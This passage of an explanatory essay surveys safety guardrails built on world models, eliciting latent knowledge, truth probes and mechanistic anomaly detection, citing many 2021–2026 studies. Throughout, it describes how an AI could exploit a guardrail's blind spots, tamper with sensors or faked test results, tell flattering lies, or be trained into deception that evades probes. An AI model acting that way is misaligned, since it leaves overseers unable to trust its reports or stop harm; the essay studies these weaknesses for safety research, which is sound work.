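These bounds use the largest error over all states and actions. Developers usually measure the average error on data similar to the training data, and this average can be much smaller than the largest error. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) point out in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* that a model can be 99% accurate on average and still fail on one crucial transition that an agent learns to visit repeatedly.

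They describe this risk with a coverage constant κ (kappa), the largest factor by which any plan under consideration could visit a situation more often than the data did. In simplified form, their result is:

largest error in a plan's value ≤ C × κ × average error on the data

C depends on how much is at stake at each step. Suppose the child is hiding behind the table in one of every 10,000 situations in the kitchen data, and the model is always wrong about those situations and right about everything else. Its average error is 0.0001. If a plan always leads to such a situation, κ is 10,000 and κ times the average error is 1, so the model's accuracy elsewhere provides no protection. If the data contain no such situation, κ is infinite.

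To find these weak spots, Dann and colleagues train a second agent that earns a reward wherever the model's predictions are wrong. They prove that the model's largest error about any plan is at most a constant times the largest reward such an agent could earn. They then retrain the model on what the agent finds. In five simulated control tasks, this reduced the error in the most sensitive regions by a factor of 1.55 to 2.2. For a pendulum, the error in those regions fell from 0.178 to 0.081, while the average error, which is the usual measure of a model's accuracy, rose from 0.055 to 0.076.

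In another experiment, they trained new agents entirely inside the learned models and then tested them in the original environment. Agents trained in the improved models came close to the best possible performance on all four tasks, while agents trained in ordinary learned models failed on three. But the method needs real data from situations where the model is wrong. Collecting it is harmless with a simulated pendulum, but developers can't let a robot spill boiling water near children to find out where its model is wrong. They would have to use dummies, accident reports or safer experiments, which might not cover the cases that matter.

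In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) measured how a search can turn a good plan into a bad one. They paired published world models, which predict how a scene will change, with a common planning method. The planner tries 300 sequences of actions, keeps the 30 that the model predicts will end closest to the goal, tries 300 more that resemble those, and repeats this for 30 rounds.

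In one task, the planner had to get through a door between two rooms. Its plan worked in 56% of cases after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, even though the model predicted that the plans kept improving. Tian's team tested 13 combinations of model, task and planner. In seven, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier round had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8% of them.

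A natural remedy is to forbid actions outside the range of the training data. In the two-room task, this reduced the share of solved problems that the planner later failed from 52% to 37%. It made no difference in a task where a robot arm moves a cube, because the bad plans combined actions within that range in a way that the model mispredicted.

The model's own predictions also did little to help identify the bad plans. Tian and colleagues tried several scores based on these predictions, including standard measures of how unusual a predicted situation is. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, none did better than 0.63. This is a serious problem for a guardrail, because a bad plan's predicted future can look as realistic as a good plan's.

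The repair uses a small extra network to estimate the movement that would lead from one predicted state to the next. The planner then penalises plans whose actions don't add up to that movement. This raised success in the two-room task from 39% to 76% and added at most about 3% to planning time. The planner had been exploiting wrong position labels in the training data, and correcting those labels raised success to 82%. A consistency check can thus be nearly as good as better data, though about a quarter of plans still failed with the check.

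These failures were missed goals rather than injuries, and the planner was searching directly against the model. An AI that plans with its own separate model might find the guardrail's errors less often. But the pressure toward those errors returns if developers train the AI to get its proposals approved, or if it can keep submitting variants until one passes.

An outsider can also attack the model through its inputs. *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (2026) describes an attack under which a planner solved 18 of 50 problems in a pushing task. With a hardened image-processing network, it solved 40, as many as without the attack. The defence protected planning only against attacks up to the strength it was trained for.

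### Ways to build a model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from 0 to 5 by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked:

| Level | What the designer provides |
|---|---|
| 0 | No world model, only assumptions hidden in the AI's training data and design |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator |
| 2 | A learned system that generates causal models, which people test by seeing whether it takes models from the scientific literature seriously enough |
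| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they soundly simplify the laws of physics |
| 5 | No world model, because the specification covers every possible world |

Level 5 is sometimes possible, because some proofs need hardly any facts about the world. For example, a proof that a program correctly sorts every list depends only on the programming language and on a computer that works.

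Engineers can write a model by hand when they know or control the environment. They choose the variables, take the rules from established science and measure the constants. Such models exist for aircraft controllers, self-driving cars, epidemics and particle physics. Theory of this kind can greatly improve safety. Dalrymple's team report that about 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a deeper understanding of civil engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

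People who write a model by hand know what it assumes and where it stops applying, so Dalrymple's team rate handwritten models at level 4 or 5. That seems too generous for an epidemic model, since nobody has derived the spread of influenza from physics. The method's main weakness is that it only works for systems simple enough for people to describe. Dalrymple's team doubt that it can produce accurate enough models of human users, the world economy or sensitive ecosystems.

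Language models could write much of the world model as a probabilistic program, in which some lines draw random numbers so that each run produces one possible future. A program for the strained plant would draw a number between 0 and 1 every hour, record a failure if it was below 0.02, and record a recovery if it was between 0.02 and 0.52. Anyone who can read code can see these figures and dispute them. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of world models for language-model agents, describes learned models as high-fidelity but hard to verify. Models in code are easier to verify and reuse, but somebody has to write a new one for each environment.

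In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026), a language model turns a set of written rules into a program. The researchers accept the program only if it has the required form and runs in isolation without breaking conditions they set in advance. A second language model can also compare the program with the rules. The researchers used 60 such programs to generate training examples for other language models, and tested those models on diagnostic questions about 20 unfamiliar worlds. Accuracy rose by 29 percentage points for a model with half a billion parameters, but by only 3 points for one with 32 billion.

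The result suggests that these programs contain useful and fairly consistent information. It doesn't show that they describe reality, because the researchers checked them against rules they had supplied themselves, and those rules could leave out facts such as the pipe under the roof.

A program can also learn its rules from experience. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that writes its theory of an unfamiliar environment as a Python program and tests each revision against everything it has observed so far. It also repeatedly simplifies the program, replacing lists of special cases with general rules. This guards against programs that only reproduce past observations, but the program can still be wrong about situations the agent hasn't observed. If a lever has opened a door on every attempt so far, a program in which it always does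 so will pass all the tests, even if the real lever breaks after its tenth use.

In *Code World Model* (2026), a coding agent controls what happens in a visual world through a program, and a learned video model turns the program's state into realistic images. A kitchen model built this way could store the child's position as a number in the code, where a harm predicate could use it, and leave the kitchen's appearance to the video model.

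Learning the whole model from data requires the least knowledge from its designers. A network learns to predict the next state from the current state and an action, and it can learn regularities that nobody could write down. The models that Tian's team tested and those that Dann's team improved were all of this kind.

The main weakness of learned models is that they can be confidently wrong in new situations. Skalse mentions a network that was supposed to distinguish types of tank but learned to distinguish night from day. Similarly, a network trained on quiet kitchens might be just as confident in its predictions about a birthday party. Using many possible models, weighted by how well they fit the data, could reveal some of the uncertainty in such predictions. Since nobody can read the network, people also need a way to find out what it predicts about harm.

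A very ambitious approach builds the world model from the laws of physics. Current theories are extremely accurate under ordinary conditions, and unsolved questions, such as those about quantum gravity, seem irrelevant to today's AI systems. The specification would have to forbid the AI from creating conditions in which these theories might fail. But nobody could simulate a kitchen molecule by molecule, because a cup of water alone contains about 8 × 10²⁴ molecules.

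The designer would instead prove that a simpler model allows everything that the detailed physics allows. A model that treats water as a fluid could then replace a model of its molecules, and the designer could combine it with models of the kettle and the floor. Dalrymple and colleagues expect producing and verifying such models to take an immense amount of computation.

Physics isn't enough to tell whether a drug is toxic either, because that depends on what human cells contain. Somebody has to learn this from observations, which brings back the uncertainty that the proof was meant to remove. But one system can combine several levels. For example, a robot's designers might have a proof about its sensors, a handwritten model of its arm and a learned model of the people around it.

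However the world model was built, a guardrail can compare the model's predictions with what happens, and stop the AI or switch it to a safe mode when they disagree. This prevents many small errors from accumulating over thousands of steps, but it can't prevent an accident that is the first visible sign of a mistake in the model.

A possible objection is that the world is too chaotic for any of these methods to model accurately enough. Dalrymple's team answer that a good model includes its own uncertainty, so the guarantee weakens when the model is less reliable. They add that an AI dangerous enough to carry out complicated plans reliably would show that accurate prediction is possible. This is a reasonable argument that such a model can exist, but the model might exist only inside the dangerous AI, in a form nobody else can use.

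### Covering human behaviour without predicting it

People are among the hardest things to model. Dalrymple's team doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both readable and highly accurate, and they note that such a model would itself be an artificial general intelligence. They suggest using nondeterminism instead. The model lists a set of things that a person might do, without saying how likely each is, and the action has to be safe for all of them:

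P(harm | s, a, b) ≤ limit, for every behaviour b in the set

A chess verifier treats the opponent this way when it covers every legal reply. The kettle robot could do the same with the child. Suppose she can run at up to two metres per second, and the robot needs 1.5 seconds to lift the kettle out of her reach. If the robot always stays at least three metres away from her, it will have time to lift the kettle whatever she decides to do. The model doesn't need to include her mood, her toys or anything else that might influence where she runs.

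But in a kitchen four metres long, the robot could hardly ever move the kettle while she is there. If the designer assumes she moves at no more than one metre per second, 1.5 metres is enough and many more routes pass the check, but the guarantee doesn't apply if she runs faster. Allowing for more of her possible behaviours makes the guarantee more robust but the robot less useful.

The designer can make the check allow some useful actions it would otherwise block by adding upper bounds on probabilities to the model. Suppose the child has a 2% chance of being burned if she runs at the robot. If the model includes only the possibility that she runs, the check has to assume she will, and a risk limit of 0.1% blocks the trip. If there is good evidence that she runs at the robot on at most 4% of trips, the risk is at most 0.08%, so the trip passes. Someone has to justify the 4% figure, but the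 check doesn't require knowing exactly how often she runs.

Nondeterminism works worst when harm depends on what people decide to do. A chatbot's user could react to almost any sentence by hurting herself. If the set of possible reactions includes everything she is physically capable of, the chatbot can't talk to her at all. To allow ordinary conversation, the designer has to exclude some reactions or limit their probabilities, which requires knowing how people respond to what they read.

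### How much of the world does the model have to include?

Skalse's view is that the model needs to predict only the variables that matter for the specification. He points out that people already prove useful things without modelling everything. A cryptographer can prove, given some assumptions, that a protocol is unbreakable without predicting what its users will do. A programmer can prove that a program will stop within a certain time without knowing what inputs it will get. An engineer can show that a bridge will withstand an earthquake of a given magnitude without modelling the earth's climate.

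He expects something similar to work for rules such as "the AI will never tamper with this sensor". Dann and colleagues give a mathematical example that supports him. Suppose a television in the background is showing static. A model that leaves out the television predicts the whole scene badly, but it assigns the correct value to every plan because the static affects none of them. A model with limited capacity may even do better by leaving out the static, since trying to predict it could distort the predictions that matter.

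Greenblatt objects that almost anything can influence those variables. He compares Skalse's idea to training a language model to predict only scientific papers, and only in lower-case letters. He thinks this would be just as hard as predicting all text, even though the task seems narrower.

The television can illustrate his point too. Static doesn't affect the kettle, but a cartoon might make the child run across the kitchen. The designer can leave the television out of the model only by showing that nothing on it affects her, or by assuming that she might run at any moment.

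The existing proofs that Skalse gives as examples work because they can rely on assumptions of the second kind. The cryptographic proof holds for any message the users send, the proof about the program holds for any input, and the bridge only has to survive an earthquake of the stated size, whatever causes it. Each proof replaces the hard-to-predict part with a worst case, and the system is still useful in that worst case. So the main question is how often we can do this without blocking most of what we want the AI to do.

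Greenblatt thinks being cautious in this way doesn't achieve much, because most of the work is in getting a model that predicts the world well at all. His example is telling safe code from code that exploits a zero-day, a vulnerability the software's makers don't yet know about. If the model can't tell them apart, the AI can never run any code. He thinks a model that could make this distinction would probably need to be nearly as intelligent as the AI.

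A world model's probabilities can be correct on average and still leave a guardrail useless. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 of an AI's programs exploits an unknown vulnerability, and that the guardrail's model reflects this rate but can't distinguish the dangerous programs from the safe ones. It therefore assigns every program a risk of 1 in 10,000. If the guardrail's risk limit is 1 in a million, it blocks every program. If the limit is 1 in 1,000, it allows every program, including the dangerous ones.

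To do better, the world model has to detect the details of a program that distinguish an attack from ordinary work. If the AI is better than the world model at finding vulnerabilities, the AI can write an attack that the model predicts will be harmless. Greenblatt seems right about guardrails that must evaluate arbitrary code by what it will do on an ordinary computer.

In chess, by contrast, a network can learn the rules much more easily than it can learn to play well, so a fairly simple model can be enough to check a very strong player. Skalse argues that this difference is common, because the number of possible strategies grows much faster than the complexity of the environment. A model of the rules may also cover positions that are new to the player.

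Even in chess, though, a learned model has to be extremely accurate. Suppose it is wrong about one position in a million. If each player has about 30 legal moves per turn, there are 30⁶, or 729 million, sequences of three moves by each side. If the mistakes are spread evenly, about 729 of these sequences end in a position where the model is wrong, and the verifier's proof might depend on one of them. Skalse acknowledges that the chess AI might target such errors, and claims only that the guarantee would be much stronger than one from human testing and that its assumptions would be easier to audit. Handwritten rules would avoid the problem, but few other environments have a complete rulebook.

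Greenblatt accepts that checking outputs can improve safety where conventional tools already work, as they do for bridges. He asks whether a new world model would let us check anything interesting that we can't check today. He thinks a readable model as capable as GPT-3, a language model from 2020, would not be much use for this, and that a useful one would have to be smarter or have very different abilities.

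Skalse answers that checks need narrow but deep models, unlike GPT-3, which was broad but shallow. His example is a detailed model of the human body, which might show whether a chemical is harmful to swallow. Nobody has such a model yet, but he thinks AI tools could help build one before too long. People could then use it to check an AI's drug designs, even if that AI had information about many things that the model left out.

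This example supports Skalse on breadth, because a model of the body can leave out nearly everything else and doesn't need to be able to plan. It also partly supports Greenblatt, because the model might have to contain more information about the body than any current AI does. The model can stay narrow only if the specification does. For example, a drug that makes people drowsy may not be toxic, but it can cause car crashes. A rule against toxic drugs can ignore those crashes, but a rule against drugs that harm people needs a world model that includes road traffic.

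Skalse's view seems right for a system with few ways to affect the world, because designers can put a worst-case limit on each one. Examples are a robot arm behind a strong barrier and a program that can send only one of three fixed messages. Greenblatt's view is more convincing for an AI that gives open-ended advice, negotiates with people or runs arbitrary software, because almost any fact about the world may then determine whether an action does harm.

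Designers can sometimes turn a task of the second type into one of the first. For example, they could let a coding agent run its programs only on an isolated computer, and prove that nothing on that computer can reach the network. The world model then has to describe the isolation rather than the programs, so the check doesn't need to recognise a zero-day. The agent can still write and test a lot of software there. But when somebody wants to use that software on an ordinary computer, the isolation no longer protects anyone, and the check has to tell safe code from dangerous code again.

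## How can anyone tell whether a learned model predicts harm?

A world model may correctly predict what any program will do on an ordinary computer and still be useless to a guardrail. If a program secretly copies the owner's passwords, the predicted video of the screen may look normal, just as the kitchen camera's video didn't show the burn.

### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes this problem with a story about an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. A learned model uses recent video from a camera in the vault and a proposed sequence of actions to predict what the camera will record next. People rate such videos, another model learns to imitate their ratings, and the AI searches for actions whose predicted video would get a good rating.

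The search can go wrong even if every prediction is right. A sequence of actions might let a thief swap the diamond for a copy, or might place a photograph of it in front of the camera. The predictor would correctly forecast a video of a diamond on its pedestal, and people would approve of what they saw. More cameras would make this harder, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on them, because a good enough planner might get around them all and the owner would have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own AI.

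Developers could use what the predictor has already worked out. If it predicts that the camera will show a diamond because a thief will cover the lens with a photograph, its internal state presumably represents the photograph. Developers could attach a reporter, an extra part that reads this internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

The presumption can fail, because a predictor that always forecasts an unchanged picture would also be right about the photograph without representing it, so no reporter could recover the truth. The argument is more convincing for complicated plans, where such a shortcut would usually predict the video incorrectly.

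### Two reporters with the same score

The obvious way to train a reporter is to use cases that people understand. A weak AI runs the vault, so any tampering is easy to see, and people label each case. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce.

The direct translator turns the predictor's internal state into human terms. For example, if the predictor stores what is at each position in space, the translator searches those positions for the diamond, then checks whether the diamond's position is inside the vault. The human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted video to infer what a person who saw them would believe.

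| What happens | What the video shows | Human label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vault stops the thief | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The thief walks out with the diamond | Empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| The thief clumsily tapes a photograph over the lens | A hand, then a crooked photograph | No | No | No |
| The thief leaves a perfect copy, out of view | Diamond | Not in the training data | No | Yes |

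Training adjusts a reporter to reduce its loss, which is the total penalty for answers that differ from the labels. Both reporters match the labels in the first three rows, so both have a loss of zero, and adding more cases like these wouldn't change that. The last row would separate the two reporters, but the developers leave it out because they can't label such cases reliably. If someone included it and labelled it from the video, the label would be "yes" and the direct translator would be penalized.

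The developers could stage a secret swap themselves and label it "no". That would rule out a reporter that simulates somebody who has seen only the video, but not one that simulates somebody who has also seen the developers' notes. The second reporter would still be wrong about a swap that the developers would have missed.

Since the data don't distinguish between the reporters, the result may depend on which is simpler, because training often favours simple solutions. The direct translator is simple if the predictor's concepts resemble ours, but if they don't, a rough model of a human observer might be simpler. Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which one training would produce.

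One could also reward some property that only the honest reporter has. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a proposal to favour reporters whose answers vary more, because the human simulator says "yes" whenever the video shows a diamond, whereas the direct translator sometimes says "no". But a dishonest reporter could vary its answers by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers. If a person who saw the video would think there was a 1% chance that the diamond was fake, this reporter would say "no" at random in 1% of such cases, without identifying which diamonds are fake.

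In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalised this worry and proved that no training strategy that relies only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest AI, even if all the feedback is correct. Such training may instead produce an AI that simulates the evaluation process. In their example, an AI answers questions about the weather using reports that include rainfall but not sunshine, so developers can reward correct answers about rainfall but can't check answers about sunshine.

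The theorem means that a guardrail's perfect record on labelled cases can't by itself guarantee honest answers about unlabelled ones. It concerns certainty, so it doesn't imply that dishonest reporters are common. It also doesn't cover methods that examine a model's internal state.

### From one diamond to every kind of harm

The vault is a fairly convenient case because the question is clear and somebody can eventually examine the diamond. Checking for harm is the more general problem that Greenblatt described, because the check has to cover every bad outcome, including those that take a very long time to appear.

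Suppose an AI proposes a new food preservative that damages people's kidneys after twenty years. In the vault example, the developers could stage a theft and see the result the same day. Labels for twenty-year effects exist only for substances that people were already eating twenty years ago, and only where doctors noticed the connection. A reporter that learned to predict "kidney disease that doctors trace to the substance" would fit those labels as well as one that learned to predict "kidney disease that the substance causes", but the first would approve a preservative whose effects nobody would ever trace.

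A narrower specification needs a less general reporter, but that reporter still has to answer honestly. Christiano and colleagues argue that honest answers to quite narrow questions may be enough to define acceptable goals for a very general AI.

### Training a model to predict harm directly

Skalse's alternative to the reporter was to train a network to output the harm variables directly. For the kettle robot, one output could be the probability that the child gets burned.

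Developers could get labels from sensors instead of from people watching videos. They could cover a dummy with heat sensors, put it in a kitchen and spill water on it thousands of times. A network trained on the sensor readings could learn to predict burns that happen behind the table, where no camera would show them. This removes the particular human simulator in the vault story, because the labels no longer depend on what a person can see.

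The same ambiguity remains in what the network has learned. It might predict when a child gets burned, or only when the dummy's sensors would register heat. Both fit the data perfectly. But if the dummy has no sensor in its throat and the robot lets the child drink from the spout, the first would predict a burn and the second would predict no heat reading.

This matters less within the range of the training data, where Skalse meant the network to be used. But the AI under supervision chooses which actions to propose, so a low error rate on cases like the training data is weak evidence that the network will be accurate on the cases the guardrail has to check.

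Greenblatt pointed out that if people could see all the relevant variables and didn't have to worry about rare catastrophic failures, they could train the AI by rating its actions. Skalse still preferred a separate model because a verifier can search it for failures that human testers would miss, as in his chess example. But the search finds only the failures that the model predicts.

### Reading the model instead of questioning it

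People wouldn't need a reporter if they could read the world model themselves. A program that simulates the vault might have a variable called "diamond in vault", which a harm predicate could refer to by name.

A variable's name may not match what it represents. If the program sets the variable from the camera image, the variable represents "the camera shows a diamond", which is the human simulator's answer. If the program instead computes the image from the variable and a second variable for whatever is in front of the lens, the name is probably accurate. Someone who reads the code can tell which the program does. The two reporters had equal scores because training used only their answers, and reading the code gives people more evidence than the answers alone.

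But they have to be able to follow the code. A program accurate enough to predict a clever theft may be millions of lines long, or use variables that people have no words for. Somebody would then have to translate those variables into human terms, and the translation could again work only in familiar cases.

Greenblatt considered this approach broadly equivalent to imitative generalisation, an older idea of training for explanations that help people make better predictions. He noted that the 2021 report contains worst-case counterexamples to it. He still wanted to see it tried where a black box would normally perform better, and suggested looking for a readable model that makes people much better at predicting the next word of a text while understanding why. A test closer to the problem would involve an AI agent that could tamper with its measurements in ways people find hard to spot from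 its actions.

### Putting the latent variables into words

Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero to build a system that still uses a neural network but gives its latent variables names in ordinary language. The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues treats direct measurements, completed computations and proofs in the training data as facts, and nearly everything else as a record that somebody said something. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* explains that the predictor then has to estimate whether each recorded claim is true.

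In the vault, a guard's note that the diamond is safe would become "the guard wrote at nine o'clock that the diamond is safe". During training, developers can make the predictor treat "the diamond is safe" as one possible explanation for the note, alongside others such as a good copy of the diamond or a dishonest guard. Afterwards they ask the predictor whether the diamond is safe rather than what a guard would write.

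This is an improvement on the original reporter. The human simulator reports what a person would say instead of what is true, and here the two are worded differently and have different roles in the data. But every statement entered as a fact is one that people could establish, so "X is true" might come to mean "careful people could establish X", which fits those examples equally well. Friedl and colleagues say their results also apply to Bengio's kind of predictor. One of them, Francis Rhys Ward, is an author of both papers.

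In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio accepted that his plan doesn't fully solve the problem and argued that it doesn't have to. He imagines a predictor that classifies each statement as true, false or unknown, and learns from statements whose truth is certain. He expects that, with enough data and computation, it would learn which statements can be deduced from what it has been given. In the worst case, it would report only what people could have deduced themselves and answer "unknown" to everything else. It might answer "unknown" about something it represents, but its confident answers would be correct.

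Whether an action will cause harm is rarely certain in advance, so Bengio would ask about the probability of harm. The claim "the probability of a burn, given all the data, is between 0.90 and 0.95" is either true or false, even while it is unsettled whether the robot will burn the child. The guardrail blocks an action unless the predictor can confirm that the probability of harm is below the limit.

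In the case of the perfect copy, the argument changes which human the predictor might simulate. A person who trusts the video would say "yes", but one who certifies only what she can prove would say "unknown", because a video of a diamond doesn't prove that a diamond is there. Simulating the second person is safe as long as she would never certify anything false, even in a situation unlike any in the data.

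If the predictor confirms only what people could establish, the guardrail is safer but less useful, because it also blocks every action whose safety people can't establish. Those are the actions for which they most wanted an AI's help. To be useful there, the predictor has to generalise beyond what people can deduce, and Bengio's argument that its predictions would still be right depends on unlimited data and computation.

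Bengio also said that he can't completely rule out that the meanings of the latent variables drift. He proposes testing whether the predictor uses words as an ordinary language model does. These tests could detect drift in familiar cases, but they might miss a word whose meaning changes only where people can't check the answers. The formal paper states what the program that sorts statements must achieve but gives no algorithm for it, and its safety result doesn't cover harm from mistakes caused by too little data.

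### Probes trained on easy cases

Most experiments on this problem use language models and a very simple reporter called a linear probe. As a language model reads a statement, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. The probe computes:

P(true) = σ(w · h)

Here h is the list of activations, each minus its average over the training examples, and w is a list with one weight for each activation. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds the results, and σ (sigma) converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. Training on labelled statements sets the weights. For a model with eight billion parameters, h might have 4,096 entries.

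A formula this short can't simulate a human observer. But a language model learns from human writing, so its activations may already represent what people would say, and the probe could find that instead of the truth.

Researchers usually report a probe's AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

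Early results with probes were encouraging. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Their best probe closed 89% of the gap in AUROC between the truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those used to train it. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reported that probes trained on simple facts generally did better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, than probes trained on the exam itself.

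Later experiments found that probes can do poorly on statements harder than those they were trained on. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) varied the number of steps needed to tell whether a statement is true. Their easiest statements had the form "The city of Paris is in France". Harder ones said how many cities on a list are in a particular country. On lists of five cities, a probe trained on lists of two scored 0.57, while one trained on lists of five scored 0.82.

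The gap between 0.57 and 0.82 is a small example of the vault problem. The model's activations contained a good deal of information about the longer lists, but the probe trained on the shorter ones couldn't extract it. Researchers could measure the gap because they had labels for the hard cases, which the owner of the vault wouldn't have.

Another result resembles the two reporters even more closely. In some early layers, probes trained on sentences like the one about Paris ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones (an AUROC near zero) when tested on sentences such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". One would expect this from a probe that had learned whether the city and the country belong together, which is the same as truth on the training sentences. Probes at middle layers did well on the negated sentences.

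In arithmetic, a probe trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three. The model may not have worked out the answers, since even a probe trained on three operations scored only 0.59 with one of the prompts. Poulis and colleagues didn't compare the probes with the model's own answers, so they couldn't tell whether the model had failed to solve the longer sums or the probe had failed to generalise to them. They also tested only models with two to nine billion parameters, which are tiny by 2026 standards.

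The good and bad results may be consistent, because transfer from easy to hard questions seems to work when the hard question also asks the model to recall a fact, and to fail when the answer depends on intermediate steps. Finding out whether an action does harm usually takes several steps. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) likewise found that probes from different tasks mostly point in different directions and fail to transfer. Its title slightly overstates the result, because its threshold for "nearly orthogonal" is a cosine similarity below 0.5, which allows angles as small as about 60 degrees.

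### What a probe finds instead of the truth

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when something else in the data stands out more than the truth. They took school maths problems with one correct and one incorrect solution, and added a character who agreed with one of the two at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than ten percentage points. Extra punctuation usually lowered it by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two.

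Some of these methods learned from easy labelled statements, and others learned from unlabelled data, for instance by looking for answers that are consistent with each other. On political statements, the results of all methods except one family of combined probes matched the speaker's political leaning more closely than the facts, even when the prompt asked about the facts.

The test was easier than the vault problem in one respect. The character's opinion had no connection with the right answer, so a method that learned from labels could have discovered that the opinion was useless. In the vault problem, human opinion agrees with the truth in every training case and differs only in the cases that matter, which are outside the training data.

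Probes seem particularly bad at detecting flattery. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes on a model with 70 billion parameters scored above 0.95 on the kind of statement they were trained on and transferred well between five types of truth, but they failed to detect lies the model told to please the user. Probes transferred to these lies considerably better in models that hadn't yet had the final training that turns them into chatbots, so that training may make such lies harder to detect.

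A probe's answers can even be backwards. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) discusses probes that scored 0.376 and 0.374 because researchers had fitted them in the wrong context. Reversing their answers would give about 0.62, so the information was still there, but someone without labels wouldn't know to reverse them. The paper also cites work by Taufeeque and colleagues and by Gupta and Jenner as evidence that rewarding a model for deception can make probes less reliable, which is a concern if an AI benefits from evading a probe.

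The experiment closest to an action check used sequences of computer commands, some of them malicious. Canavan and colleagues trained a probe only on easy statements from a dataset of size comparisons, then used it to rank the commands. It scored 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model and 0.67 with an eight-billion-parameter model. When at least 99% of the training commands were safe, as they would be in practice, no other method exceeded 0.75.

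A score of 0.87 is useful for choosing which commands a person should look at first. It is far too low for a guardrail that has to keep the risk below one in a million, because a randomly chosen malicious sequence would look safer than a randomly chosen safe one about one time in eight. The larger model's better result is encouraging, but it is a single comparison.

If a weak probe's uncertainty were reliable, a guardrail could make up for the weakness by blocking whatever the probe is unsure about. Canavan and colleagues mixed maths problems with political opinions that have no right answer. Every method they tested was about as confident about the opinions as about the maths. They warn that such failures could stay hidden, perhaps until something goes catastrophically wrong, because people would use these methods where they have no labels to reveal a mistake.

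A great advantage of methods without labels is that human labelling mistakes can't distort their results. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) includes a task on which five people agreed but were right only 60% of the time. Prompting a model with their labels failed to bring out its full ability. The same paper describes a task designed to make its unsupervised method fail, in which the better poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The method couldn't find this rule because the model didn't already associate the sun with good poetry. A hospital's own definition of harm, with its particular baseline and exceptions, might be just as hard to find without labels.

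### Telling the model how good its feedback is

In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) tried to change the training so that it no longer favours the human simulator. Each training prompt describes how reliable the evaluator is. After training, the developers describe an ideal evaluator in the prompt and hope that the model gives the answer such an evaluator would reward.

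In their test, a model judged whether a user's answer to a simple addition problem was right. When the user was wrong, the model earned 1 point for saying so and s points for agreeing, where s was between 0.5 and 1.5. A label in the prompt stated how suggestible the evaluator was. The researchers then tested the model with the label for an evaluator who can't be swayed at all, a level it had never seen. False agreement fell from 47.9% for a model trained without the labels to 21.6%, and accuracy rose from 51.5% to 73.8%. In three of the nine training runs, the model failed to learn the honest behaviour.

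The test was easier than the vault problem. Whenever s was below 1, the honest answer already earned a higher reward than agreement, so the evaluator rewarded the truth in many training cases. In the vault, no evaluator can recognise the perfect copy, and the model might take "an ideal evaluator" to mean a very attentive person watching the same video. Harris and colleagues present their experiments as a proof of concept.

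### Detecting tampering by its mechanism

A guardrail may be able to block an action without finding out what happened to the diamond. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes checking how the predictor arrives at its forecast. In ordinary cases, it forecasts a picture of a diamond because the diamond stays where it is. If it forecasts the same picture through a different internal process, something unusual is happening, and the guardrail can block the action without translating the predictor's internal representations into human terms.

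The detector needs a trusted set of cases that define what is normal. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) left all tampering out of this set because people can't label examples of tampering that fools them. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) compares each new case with the trusted ones using influence functions, which estimate how much the outputs for two inputs depend on the same network parameters. If this overlap is small for every trusted case, the model has probably produced the new output by an unfamiliar mechanism.

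Mallen's team reported an AUROC of 0.95 for detecting their quirky models' untruthful answers this way. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) then tried many different detectors in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. Some did very well on particular tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks. The researchers conclude that the technique may be good enough for low-stakes uses but probably needs further advances before high-stakes use.

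Even a score of 0.95 would leave many false alarms. Suppose a detector catches 85% of tampering and also flags 10% of ordinary cases, which is roughly what such a score allows. If one case in a thousand involves tampering, the detector flags about a hundred innocent cases for each case of tampering it catches. New ways of doing harmless things also use unfamiliar mechanisms, so the AI's most original ideas would probably trigger the detector most often.

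These experiments are also easier than the problem they are meant to represent. Greenblatt has said that people could have detected the tampering in his own team's work by inspecting the AI's actions. The 2023 benchmarks are built on the assumption that developers can tolerate some tampering, as long as they use it to improve their detectors and eventually eliminate it. That is reasonable for an AI that occasionally fakes its test results, because developers can learn from each fake they discover, but not for an action whose first undetected failure would be a catastrophe.

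## Can an action be checked when several models and definitions remain plausible?

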